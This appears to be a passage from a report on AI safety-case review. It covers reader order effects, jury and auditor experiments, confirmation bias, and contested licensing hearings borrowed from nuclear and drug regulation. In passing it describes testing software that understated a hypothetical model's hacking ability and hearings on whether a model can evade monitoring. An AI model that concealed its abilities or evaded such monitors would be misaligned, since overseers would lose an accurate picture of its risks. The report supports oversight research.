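The safety case might act as an anchor, a starting point from which she moves too little. She could accept the new score and still think of Larch as a poor hacker. *Anchoring Revisited* describes several explanations for this effect. One is that people adjust away from the anchor and stop at the first plausible answer. Psychologists now generally accept another explanation, that people test whether the anchor itself is correct and so mostly think of facts that fit it. For example, someone asked whether Germany's average temperature is above or below 20°C may start by remembering hot summers.

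The evaluator's report might instead count for too much because she read it last, which psychologists call a recency effect. (The opposite, extra weight for whatever came first, is a primacy effect.)

Confirmation bias is the habit of looking for evidence that supports a view one already holds. The executive would show it if she asked her staff to look for mistakes in the evaluator's test but not in the company's own. The bias doesn't depend on which document she read first, since an executive eager to release Larch could do the same after reading the evaluator's report first.

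Researchers can distinguish anchoring from recency by swapping the order of the documents. If the first document has more influence in both orders, readers are anchoring, and if the last one does, they are giving too much weight to recent evidence. To detect confirmation bias, researchers also have to track what evidence readers seek, perhaps by letting them choose which test records to open. According to *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias*, researchers largely agree that order matters but disagree about the direction. They often attribute primacy to confirmation bias, so the effects can overlap.

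The size of the disagreement may also matter. *Sequential information processing in persuasion* proposes that people interpret a new message to fit their first impression unless the two obviously conflict. When they do, the new message can seem even more different than it is. If this applies to safety cases, an executive might explain away a mildly worded objection but overreact to a blunt one.

### The belief-adjustment model

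In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published a model that predicts when each effect will occur. In the version for judging whether a single claim is true, which *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) restates, a person's belief is a number from 0 to 1 and each piece of evidence has a strength from -1 to 1. The person adjusts the belief after each piece:

- Supporting evidence: new belief = old belief + strength × (1 − old belief)
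- Opposing evidence: new belief = old belief + strength × old belief, where the strength is negative

Opposing evidence therefore has a larger effect on a confident person, whose belief has more room to drop. Suppose the executive starts with a belief of 0.5 that Larch is safe, the safety case has a strength of +0.6, and the evaluator's finding has a strength of -0.6.

| Order | Belief after the first document | Belief after the second document |
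|---|---|---|
| Safety case, then finding | 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 | 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.32 |
| Finding, then safety case | 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.68 |

After reading the same two documents, she thinks Larch is probably dangerous or probably safe, depending on which she read last. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, the order would not matter. If the safety case made the odds of safety four times higher and the finding made them four times lower, she would end at her starting probability of 0.5 in either order.

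The gap between the two results is 0.36, the product of the two strengths (0.6 × 0.6), whatever she believed at the start. With strengths of +0.2 and -0.2, the gap would be only 0.04. In this model, order matters most when a strong safety case is set against a strong objection, which is also when the decision is hardest. Order makes no difference when both documents support the same conclusion.

The developer does worse here when it presents its case first, but developers usually get to reply to the finding. If Larch's developer gave a reply half as strong as its original case, the executive's belief would rise from 0.32 to about 0.52.

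The model can also predict primacy. Qiao and Lagnado explain in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step* that Hogarth and Einhorn expected it when people judge only once, at the end of a short, simple series of evidence. In a complex task, they expected recency even with a single final judgment, because people struggle to combine so much information from memory and instead adjust their belief one piece at a time. A long safety case and a technical objection are surely complex, so the model predicts that the executive will favor whatever she read last, even if she waits until the end to decide.

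### Experiments on jurors and professionals

Qiao and Lagnado tested that prediction in 2025 with 159 people recruited online. Everyone read about a murder case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British woman wrongly convicted of killing her two baby sons. The case had four pieces of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defense, and the researchers varied which side came first. One group estimated the probability of guilt after every piece, and the other only after reading each side's full set.

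Among the 81 people who judged piece by piece, the average final estimate was 67 percent when the prosecution came last and 48 percent when the defense did. The order also affected their verdicts. Among the 78 who judged each set as a whole, the order made no significant difference to estimates or verdicts, contrary to Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for complex tasks. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that these people fitted the evidence into a single story, so the order mattered less.

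In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first side piece by piece and the second side as a whole. Their final estimates were 61 percent with the prosecution last and 55 percent with the defense last, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The recency effect therefore seems to depend on how people judge the later evidence. An executive who revised her opinion of Larch after each of an evaluator's objections would be more susceptible to it than one who read the whole report first.

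People who judged the evidence as a whole, though, may have forgotten or played down some of it. The researchers also asked how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty or innocent, and used Bayes' rule to work out what each person should conclude from those answers. When the defense came last, people who judged whole sets should have averaged 63 percent, but they averaged 50. The piece-by-piece judgments fitted the predictions better, even though they depended on order. Both can be true because the researchers predicted each judgment from the one before it, so small errors could accumulate, and because people may have rated the same evidence as stronger when it came later.

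The participants were members of the public doing a nine-minute task with nothing at stake. Earlier studies of legal judgments also had conflicting results. Qiao and Lagnado cite three from 1982 to 1985 in which the side that went first had an advantage, and a larger number, beginning in 1959, in which the later evidence had the advantage. They think differences in how researchers asked for judgments may explain some of the conflict.

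Professional experience does not reliably prevent order effects. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) reported that auditors, who often have to weigh evidence as it arrives, gave more weight to later evidence. In *Tax Professionals Belief Revision*, Pei, Reckers and Wyndelts asked tax professionals about cases where the correct treatment was unclear. Experienced professionals were influenced by the order of the information but not by their client's preference. Inexperienced professionals showed the reverse pattern. An experienced safety executive might similarly resist colleagues who want a launch and still give too much weight to the last report she read.

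Training doesn't reliably remove the effect either. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) found a recency effect even after training meant to help people understand the task. The effect was larger when the conflicting pieces of evidence were further apart, as the model predicts.

Zhang, Johnson and Wang (1996), in *Order Effects and Frequency Learning in Belief Updating*, gave 40 students practice instead of instruction. The students played a ship's captain deciding whether an approaching plane was friendly. They learned whether the plane was on a commercial route and whether it identified itself as a commercial aircraft, and after each decision they found out whether they were right. When the two clues conflicted, the true chance that the plane was friendly was 50 percent. After 50 rounds, students still rated the plane as more likely to be friendly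 if the reassuring clue came last. *Learning from examples does not prevent order effects in belief revision* (2010) reached a similar conclusion from three experiments with a similar task.

### Do safety cases encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias in the people who write them. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) reports her criticism that writers start by presuming the system is safe, look for evidence that it is, and tend to ignore evidence that it isn't. The problem is worse if they start writing once the system is finished, when there is more pressure to show that it is safe.

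If she is right, changing the order in which executives read documents will not be enough. An executive can weigh a safety case perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion if its author never looked for the most damaging evidence. An outside red team can help because it looks for that evidence.

Both sides can cite the loss of a British military Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and had missed the key dangers. He warned against using safety cases to assume safety instead of managing risk, which supports Leveson. But he concluded that the aircraft would not have been lost if its safety case had been prepared with proper skill and care. One accident isn't enough to tell whether engineers using a different method would have been less biased.

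Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, defend safety cases only in part. They reject criticisms that rest on a false premise, such as the idea that engineers only ever write safety cases at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also admit there is little evidence that safety cases work. The main review of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews in which practitioners described their own experience, and reports of successful projects were "little more than detailed anecdotes".

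Habli and colleagues propose comparing safety cases with other methods on real projects. For aircraft software, researchers could compare a safety case with a detailed list of hazards and with the records that an existing software standard requires, then count the safety problems the software causes over five years. They acknowledge that this would be expensive and consider observational case studies more practical. Five years would also be far too long for a frontier AI developer, which replaces its models every few months.

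Hawkins accepts that confirmation bias is a weakness of current practice, and proposes that authors of safety cases should have to look for reasons why each step of the argument might be false and deal with them before moving on to the next. People who had not helped to write the case would then review it, possibly several times during development. He thinks it is a mistake to leave all the criticism to a final outside review, because authors can then concentrate on the positive evidence, and the criticism comes when changes are expensive.

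His example is an insulin pump. The safety case begins with three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. When the authors look for challenges, they learn from the use of earlier pumps that patients can be allergic to the materials, so they add a fourth hazard and a new claim. They also record the challenges they have answered, so that later readers can see what they considered. METR preserves similar information when it publishes its review of a developer's report as it was before revision.

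The example illustrates the method but doesn't test it, because Hawkins chose both the flaw and the challenge that exposed it. He leaves trials by independent developers on more complex systems to future work. Authors may also pick challenges they already know how to answer. Both sides have a plausible account of how the bias arises, but neither Hawkins nor Habli and colleagues measure how often it distorts a safety case or whether their remedies reduce it.

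### Procedures worth testing

A company could have each decision-maker read both documents alone and write down an opinion before the group discusses them. The outsiders who reviewed DeepMind's safety case did their first reading this way. This stops the first person to speak from influencing everyone else, but a reader may still favor one document because of when she read it. To counter this, half of the group could read the evaluator's report first. In the worked example, half would then end at 0.32 and half at 0.68, which averages to 0.5, the answer Bayes' rule gives. Anthropic's two executives could each start with a different document.

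Simultaneous submission would prevent executives from approving a safety case before they see the objections to it. Evaluators would need a draft of the developer's argument if they planned to criticize it, but not if they were writing an independent assessment. The two sides could first correct each other's factual errors, which is the most useful part of cooperative review, and then submit their final texts on the same day. This could delay a release if the evaluator needed more time.

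Both sides also need a right of reply, so the order of replies has to be settled. In English criminal trials the defense can make the final statement before the verdict, whereas in American federal trials the prosecution gets a final rebuttal. A developer that answers an objection and then makes the decision itself always has the last word. Letting the evaluator go last would suit a system where the developer bears the burden of proof, but it could make a weak objection look stronger than it is. If both sides submitted their replies at the same time, neither would have the advantage of going last.

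Finally, executives could read everything before they estimate how safe the model is. Qiao and Lagnado's results suggest that this might reduce recency effects, but also that people could overlook evidence when they judge it all together. As a compromise, executives could rate the strength of each piece of evidence separately, without keeping a running estimate of safety, and then check their final judgment against those ratings.

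None of the experiments above tested these procedures on AI safety cases. A suitable test would give safety engineers several invented cases, each with an objection that the researchers know to be valid or mistaken. The researchers would vary which document came first and whether readers gave estimates along the way or only at the end. They would need to measure accuracy as well as order effects, because a procedure that led everyone to reject a valid objection would eliminate order effects without improving the decision.

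Finding enough qualified readers would be difficult. Qiao and Lagnado had 81 people in the group that showed a 19-point difference, and far fewer decide on releases at any one company. Researchers could recruit engineers and evaluators from several organizations and have each person judge multiple cases.

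## Contested review: opposing cases and licensing hearings

Executives who review an objection are still judging their own company's argument, however carefully they read it. In a contested review, an opposing party presents its own case to a decision-maker separate from both sides. No AI law gives outside evaluators such a hearing before release, so evidence on how these hearings work comes from other fields. The United States has held contested hearings on nuclear reactors for decades, and its drug regulator uses a milder form.

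### Putting an AI model on trial

In 2024 Clymer and colleagues proposed that companies and regulators read a risk case alongside each safety case, "effectively putting advanced AI systems 'on trial'". They wanted to address a problem Leveson had described, in which a safety case leaves out an important danger and the reviewer doesn't notice. Outside experts would write the risk case, and the two sides would answer each other several times, partly in person. A regulator or an industry committee would then weigh both cases and decide. Regulators could also fund red-teaming organizations so that the risk case gets at least as much expert effort as the safety case.

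A risk case goes further than a list of objections by arguing that the model is dangerous. If an evaluator objects that the hypothetical model Larch had only ten minutes for each hacking task, that weakens the safety case but doesn't show that Larch is dangerous. A risk case would argue that a novice with Larch and two free weekends could break into a small company's network, with evidence for each step. The developer could then challenge that argument, perhaps by showing that its filters would block one of the steps.

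Unlike a criminal court, which presumes that the defendant is innocent, the reader of a safety case presumes that the system is unsafe. As an example of an acceptable limit, Clymer and colleagues mention a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe while the system is in use. If the decision-maker concluded that Larch had a 1 percent chance, ten times that limit, the safety case would fail even though Larch would very probably never cause a catastrophe. The experts who write a risk case therefore don't have to show that disaster is likely.

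Buhl and colleagues briefly support the idea, suggesting that a regulator could receive a safety case from the developer and either a risk case or a red team's criticism from a third party, which might reduce confirmation bias. But they see outside involvement as a goal for a mature system and think regulators can start using safety cases without it. They put more weight on the reviewing body having expertise, time, access to the model and the power to demand information. These priorities are sensible, because a regulator that can't judge one technical argument is unlikely to do better with two conflicting ones. Still, a good opponent makes the regulator's work easier by pointing out where to look.

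Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain why an opponent can help even if the opponent is also biased. They compare safety case writers to a defense lawyer, who can argue one-sidedly because the prosecutor is biased in the opposite direction. They cite a missile defense system whose outside reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch. One person involved thought the reviewers found the risk partly because they weren't trying to confirm that the system was safe.

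In the procedure that Barrett and colleagues recommend, the team that writes a safety case first criticizes its own work, then colleagues outside the team do so, and then outsiders. The team revises the case after each round. Despite the courtroom comparison, this procedure has no judge, because the developer decides which revisions are enough. The two sides' biases will cancel out only if both sides have comparable skill and evidence, and an AI developer has far more evidence than any outsider.

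The same paper shows how much one successful objection can lower confidence in a safety case. It examines a safety case fragment with seven parts, all of which must be true. Treating the parts as independent, it finds that each needs a probability of about 99.3 percent for the whole to reach 95 percent (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). If an opponent convinced the decision-maker that one part was only 80 percent likely, the whole would fall to about 77 percent (0.8 × 0.993⁶ ≈ 0.77).

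### Rules for a hearing

A hearing on Larch could follow rules like these.

| What the procedure needs | A possible rule for Larch |
|---|---|
| A separate decision-maker | Three people with no ties to the developer or the evaluator can refuse or restrict the release |
| Access to evidence | The developer hands over its test records and the unredacted safety case, and gives the evaluator 30 days with the model |
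| Deadlines | The evaluator submits its risk case within 40 days, and the panel decides within 30 days of the last reply |
| A burden of proof | If the panel remains undecided about whether Larch is safe enough, the developer may not release it |
| A right of reply | Each side answers the other in writing, and the panel can question both |
| Written reasons | The panel publishes its answer to every objection, and either side can appeal |

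Few people could serve on such a panel today. Buhl and colleagues expect that regulators may need to pay unusually high salaries to attract experts from industry. They suggest a new reviewing body could begin by giving advice and take on the power to decide once it has more experience. They also mention an appeals process and regular audits as checks on the body.

In Barrett and colleagues' method, a doubt that nobody can confirm or refute leaves the affected claim unsupported, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the conclusion. This protects the public when a developer has never collected the necessary evidence. But it also rewards an opponent for abusing the burden of proof by raising doubts that no experiment could settle, such as whether Larch has an undetectable ability. A hearing therefore needs a minimum standard that an objection must meet before the developer has to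 answer it.

### Objecting to a nuclear license

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors. When a company applies to build one, people whose interests the license could harm may ask for a contested hearing, usually before an Atomic Safety and Licensing Board. The NRC describes the presiding officials as independent legal and technical judges. They work separately from the agency staff who review the application.

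Boards have traditionally accepted objectors who live within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor. Distance would be a poor test for AI, since someone who used Larch to attack a hospital could be on another continent. An AI regulator might instead let any accredited evaluator object.

Objectors must submit a "contention", the NRC's word for a specific point of dispute. They must explain its basis, cite the passages they dispute, and support it with facts or expert opinion. The point must also matter to a finding the NRC has to make. A board would reject the equivalent of "Larch is dangerous". It might accept the claim that the developer's score of 2 in 40 is wrong because the testing software stopped half the attempts early, if the objector attached the records and an expert's explanation.

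In November 2026 the NRC published a new rule for contested hearings, which applies to proceedings it announces from 3 December. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, objectors must now also identify the legal requirement behind each contention and say whether the application handles the matter inadequately or omits it. If an objector complains only that an analysis is missing, the company can supply one, and the objector must then raise a new contention to dispute its quality.

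The NRC proposed making objectors argue the merits of a contention before a board decided whether to hear it, and restricting representation by non-lawyers. It dropped both proposals. Either change would have made objecting much harder for small groups, and most organizations that evaluate AI models are small.

Once a board admits a contention, the company has the burden of proof. The board takes written and oral evidence and issues a written decision, which the losing side can appeal to the Commission and then to a federal court. But the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in June 2025 that only a party to the hearing can go to court. Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court Decides Nuclear Regulatory Commission Procedural Issue* explains that the case concerned a private storage site for nuclear waste. Some challengers had tried and failed to join the hearing, while others had only commented on the environmental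 review and written to the Commission with their concerns. An outside evaluator who sends a developer informal feedback would resemble the second group, and under the same rule could not challenge the decision in court, however serious the finding.

Contested hearings have occasionally blocked a reactor's license, at least for a time. In January 1984 a licensing board refused an operating license for the Byron plant in Illinois because it lacked confidence in the quality of the contractors' work. The objectors' challenge forced the company to give more evidence about its reinspection of that work, and after further hearings the board approved the plant in October.

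### New evidence and secret evidence

Objectors often learn something important after the deadline for contentions. Under the test the NRC adopted in 2012, they had to show that the information had not been available earlier, that it differed materially from what had been available, and that they had filed promptly after getting it. A shortage of money or staff did not excuse a late filing.

Reopening a closed record is harder. The objector must raise a significant safety or environmental issue, support it with sworn statements from qualified people, and show that the new evidence would probably have changed the result. The request must also be timely, although a board may consider an exceptionally grave issue even if it is raised late.

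Under the 2026 rule, this harder standard applies sooner in some cases. Each hearing notice must now include a "Standard Hearing Completion Date". After that date, a contention that raises a new issue must meet the standard for reopening the record, according to the National Law Review.

Boards will also start hearings earlier, as soon as practicable after admitting a contention, instead of waiting for the NRC's staff to finish their technical review. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that Matt Pociask, the agency's general counsel, expects the hearing to end before the staff's review or at the same time. This could save months. But if the staff discover a flaw after the hearing closes, an objector who wants to rely on it may have to meet the reopening standard. The staff can still demand changes or refuse to recommend the license, even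 if the hearing stays closed.

Nuclear applications contain trade secrets and security details. Objectors can sometimes read these under a protective order, which limits who may see the material and what they may do with it. In many proceedings they have ten days from the hearing notice to ask for sensitive documents, and must show that they probably qualify as a party and need the information. Anyone who wants to read how a plant protects itself from attack must also pass a background check. The NRC has templates for these orders, and a presiding officer can review a refusal of access. An objector can therefore use secret evidence before the judges without revealing it to the public.

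Objectors don't get to see every document. In 2012 the NRC's staff had to disclose all documents that supported their review, even those unrelated to any contention, according to the agency's *Amendments to Adjudicatory Process Rules and Related Requirements* (2012). The 2026 rule abolishes the staff's hearing file and confirms the common practice of leaving out unpublished drafts and certain internal messages. A similar exclusion in an AI hearing could hide important evidence. METR, for instance, discovered the miscounted survey answer only through Anthropic's summaries of internal conversations.

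### When nobody objects

Federal law requires a hearing before the NRC issues a permit to build a power reactor, even if nobody objects. In an uncontested hearing, the judges traditionally asked whether the staff's review had been adequate and whether the record contained enough evidence to support the permit, without repeating the review. In a contested hearing, they decide the disputed points for themselves, so an objection leads to a much closer examination, but only of those points.

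The NRC made the uncontested hearing much simpler in 2026. Its April rule, *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), removed requirements that the law does not impose. A June policy statement turns the hearings into early, informal public meetings without specific, detailed findings, as described in Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026). The agency says this lets the public express its views early without the burden of a contested hearing and gives the staff more time for the safety review, as quoted in American Nuclear Society's *NRC making changes to mandatory hearings timeline* (2026). But judges at an early meeting can't check a review that the staff have barely begun. A bill in Congress would abolish these hearings, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026).

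The NRC can keep its hearings light because its staff examine every application, whether or not anyone objects. American AI regulators have no equivalent staff review before release. If the United States introduced contested hearings for AI and nothing else, a model that no evaluator had time to oppose would go on sale without any independent examination.

### The FDA's advisory committees

Clymer and colleagues cite the advisory committees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as an example of the deliberation they want. The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts for advice on a difficult drug application. The company presents its evidence, FDA reviewers present their own analysis, and members of the public may speak. The committee then discusses the application and usually votes on specific questions, but the FDA makes the decision.

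Clymer and colleagues recommend four features of these meetings: the members are outside experts, the public can often participate, discussions that don't involve sensitive intellectual property become public, and the members hold a formal vote. The FDA's own reviewers are at least as important, because they can reanalyze the data from a company's trials instead of relying on its summary. In a similar meeting about Larch, a government institute would run the hacking tests itself and present its score next to the developer's.

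A regulator can also approve a product after its advisory committee rejects the main evidence for it, as the FDA did with aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. One large trial had seemed to show a benefit and another had not. The FDA's clinical reviewers favored the drug, while an FDA statistician disagreed in the same set of documents. In November 2020, the committee voted on whether the favorable trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

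The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021. It relied on a different argument, that the drug removed a protein from the brain, which was reasonably likely to help patients. It had not asked the committee to vote on that argument. Three committee members resigned in protest, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. The meeting made public how weak the experts thought the evidence was, but it gave them no chance to respond to the argument the FDA used to approve the drug.

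Such reversals are not typical. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross found that the FDA went against 22 percent of its committees' recommendations between 2008 and 2015, and was stricter than the committee in about three quarters of those cases. An AI company that decides for itself whether to release a system would have a much stronger incentive than the FDA to overrule an unfavorable vote.

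### The handover of the Nimrod safety case

Cooperative review can fail even when an independent adviser takes part. In 2006, a Nimrod aircraft caught fire in flight over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had prepared its safety case for a project team at the Ministry of Defence, and QinetiQ was the team's independent adviser.

Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that BAE Systems had left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". One of these was the fire hazard that he linked to the loss of the aircraft. He concluded that, at the 2004 meetings where BAE Systems handed over its work, the company gave the impression that the task was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left unresolved.

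QinetiQ was supposed to catch such problems, but according to Haddon-Cave it had not read BAE Systems' reports and asked no intelligent questions at the handover meetings. It later supported the work, and the project team signed the work off. Haddon-Cave found that many people assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, which made the safety case seem like paperwork.

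An opponent assigned to write a risk case would probably have started with the unresolved hazards. A decision-maker who had to give written reasons for accepting each hazard would also have struggled to accept one that nobody had classified. But a much simpler rule might also have worked, such as requiring BAE Systems to list every open hazard on the first page and QinetiQ to confirm in writing that it had read the reports. This example strongly supports making advisers read the reports, but it is weaker evidence that only a contested hearing would have saved the aircraft.

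Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that the people responsible for a system would concentrate on what could go wrong with it. Clymer and colleagues use the term differently. In their 2024 proposal, the developer still writes a safety case, and somebody else writes the risk case.

### Experiments on organized disagreement

In 1986, David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan compared three ways for a group to make a business decision. In devil's advocacy, some members make a recommendation and others criticize it without offering an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, some members make a recommendation and others instead develop a rival one from opposing assumptions. In the consensus method, everyone discusses the problem until they reach a decision they can all accept.

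Groups that used either form of organized disagreement, dialectical inquiry or devil's advocacy, made better recommendations and identified better assumptions than consensus groups. Dialectical inquiry produced better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of consensus groups were more satisfied, accepted their group's decision more readily and were more eager to keep working together.

A red team that criticizes a safety case resembles a devil's advocate, and a risk case is closer to dialectical inquiry. The experiment therefore gives some support to Clymer and colleagues, especially if the main danger is a hidden assumption. The lower satisfaction also matters, because an evaluator may need the same developer's cooperation next year. But the groups in the experiment made their own decisions after arguing, with no judge, no secret evidence and no commercial launch at stake. The business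 problems also had no correct answer to check against, so the researchers relied on ratings of quality.

Later work makes the advantage of a full counterproposal less certain. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of such experiments found fairly clear benefits from devil's advocacy, compared with following an expert's recommendation, but less clear benefits from dialectical inquiry. In 2001 Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated more original thinking than people who played the devil's advocate. If that applies to AI, a developer would gain more by inviting an evaluator who really doubts its safety case than by assigning an employee to attack it.

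In an older experiment on how lawyers search for evidence, Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker (1973) had law students investigate a case, either for one side or for the court as a whole. Those who represented one side searched harder when the first facts they found were bad for their client. An evaluator assigned to prove Larch dangerous might likewise continue after several failed attacks, when a neutral tester would stop. In the experiment, the extra searching also made the evidence look more evenly balanced than it was. A decision-maker who hears one safety case and one risk case could therefore wrongly conclude that the truth lies halfway between them.

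### The price of opposition

Critics of contested hearings usually complain that they take too long. The NRC's licensing hearings often lasted years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, presents the criticism that the process was formalistic and expensive and that many disputes had little to do with safety. The NRC proposed its new rule partly to simplify procedures and reduce burdens, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to streamline hearing timelines under new rule* (2026). Whether the old hearings were worth the time and money also depends on how many safety problems they uncovered.

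Even the NRC's new timetable would be slow for AI. The agency expects to complete most hearings in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in less than six. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so a 13.5-month hearing on GPT-5 could have ended after its successor appeared. A shorter hearing is possible, since METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's risk report in 63 days, but that review had no opposing side, formal replies or appeal.

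A company that applies to the NRC to build a reactor with an already approved design can usually have a faster hearing, because the agency has settled most questions about the design. An AI regulator could do something similar with the parts of a safety case that stay the same from one model to the next. For example, it might hold a long hearing on a developer's monitoring system, and then a short one for each new model on whether it can evade that system.

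Opposition also makes people more guarded. When METR asked about Opus 4's training, Anthropic investigated and corrected its own statement. If an opponent had asked the same question at a hearing, the company's lawyers might have advised staff to answer as narrowly as possible and to stop writing down their doubts. Disclosure rules can force a company to hand over documents, but they can't make engineers volunteer suspicions that nobody has written down.

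Objectors can misuse a hearing as well. A rival company could pay for a risk case to delay Larch by two months, and an evaluator could hold back its best evidence until the developer had no time to answer it. The NRC discourages the first tactic by requiring contentions to be specific and supported, and the second by applying tests to late filings. Those rules also exclude honest objectors who have good reason for concern but lack the documents to support it, which is the usual situation for someone outside an AI laboratory.

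### One late finding in both systems

| | Cooperative review | Contested review |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The developer | A regulator or panel separate from both sides |
| What the outsider can see | Whatever the developer agrees to share | Whatever the rules require, with a protective order for secrets |
| What happens if the evidence is inconclusive | The developer can still release the model | The developer loses if it has the burden of proof |
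| How a small error is corrected | The developer can fix it in days | The decision-maker may consider it too minor to hear |
| How a late finding is treated | The developer can consider it at any time or ignore it | The decision-maker must rule on whether to hear it, and may reject it as late |
| What the public can read | Whatever the contract and the developer's redactions allow | The arguments and the written decision, except for protected material |
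| What usually goes wrong | Evaluators soften criticism to keep their access | Hearings cause delay, and developers volunteer less |

Suppose the developer releases Larch on 1 March with a reported score of 2 out of 40. On 20 April an outside evaluator receives the detailed test records for the first time. They show that the software cut off half the attempts, and a corrected test gives a score of 19.

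In a cooperative review, the evaluator sends the records to the developer's safety team that afternoon. The team confirms the mistake in three days. On 30 April the developer limits Larch's help with hacking to customers it has checked and revises its safety case to argue that its filters make up for the higher score. The evaluator thinks the filters are too weak, but its contract requires approval before publication, and its report appears on 30 June. If the executives had decided against the restriction, the evaluator could not have appealed to anyone.

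In a contested system, a panel approves the release in February and closes the record. On 25 April the evaluator asks the panel to reopen it. The developer objects that the evidence is late and that the filters would have justified the release anyway. The panel finds that the evaluator could not have obtained the records sooner, and that the original decision depended heavily on the score of 2. On 12 May it reopens the case and orders the same restriction that the cooperative review achieved 12 days earlier. On 20 June it issues its final decision, which keeps the restriction until the developer shows that the filters stop novices. The developer must comply with the order but may appeal.

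If the corrected score were 5, the developer's engineers could still fix the software and publish the new number within a week, but the panel would probably refuse to reopen the case because that score would not have changed its decision. The panel might also reject the score of 19 if the evaluator had received the records in January and not opened them until April, unless the panel considered the danger exceptionally grave.

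An evaluator with access to both procedures could send the records to the engineers on the first day, then go to the panel if the developer had not restricted Larch by an agreed date. That date would have to be early enough for the request to the panel to count as prompt.
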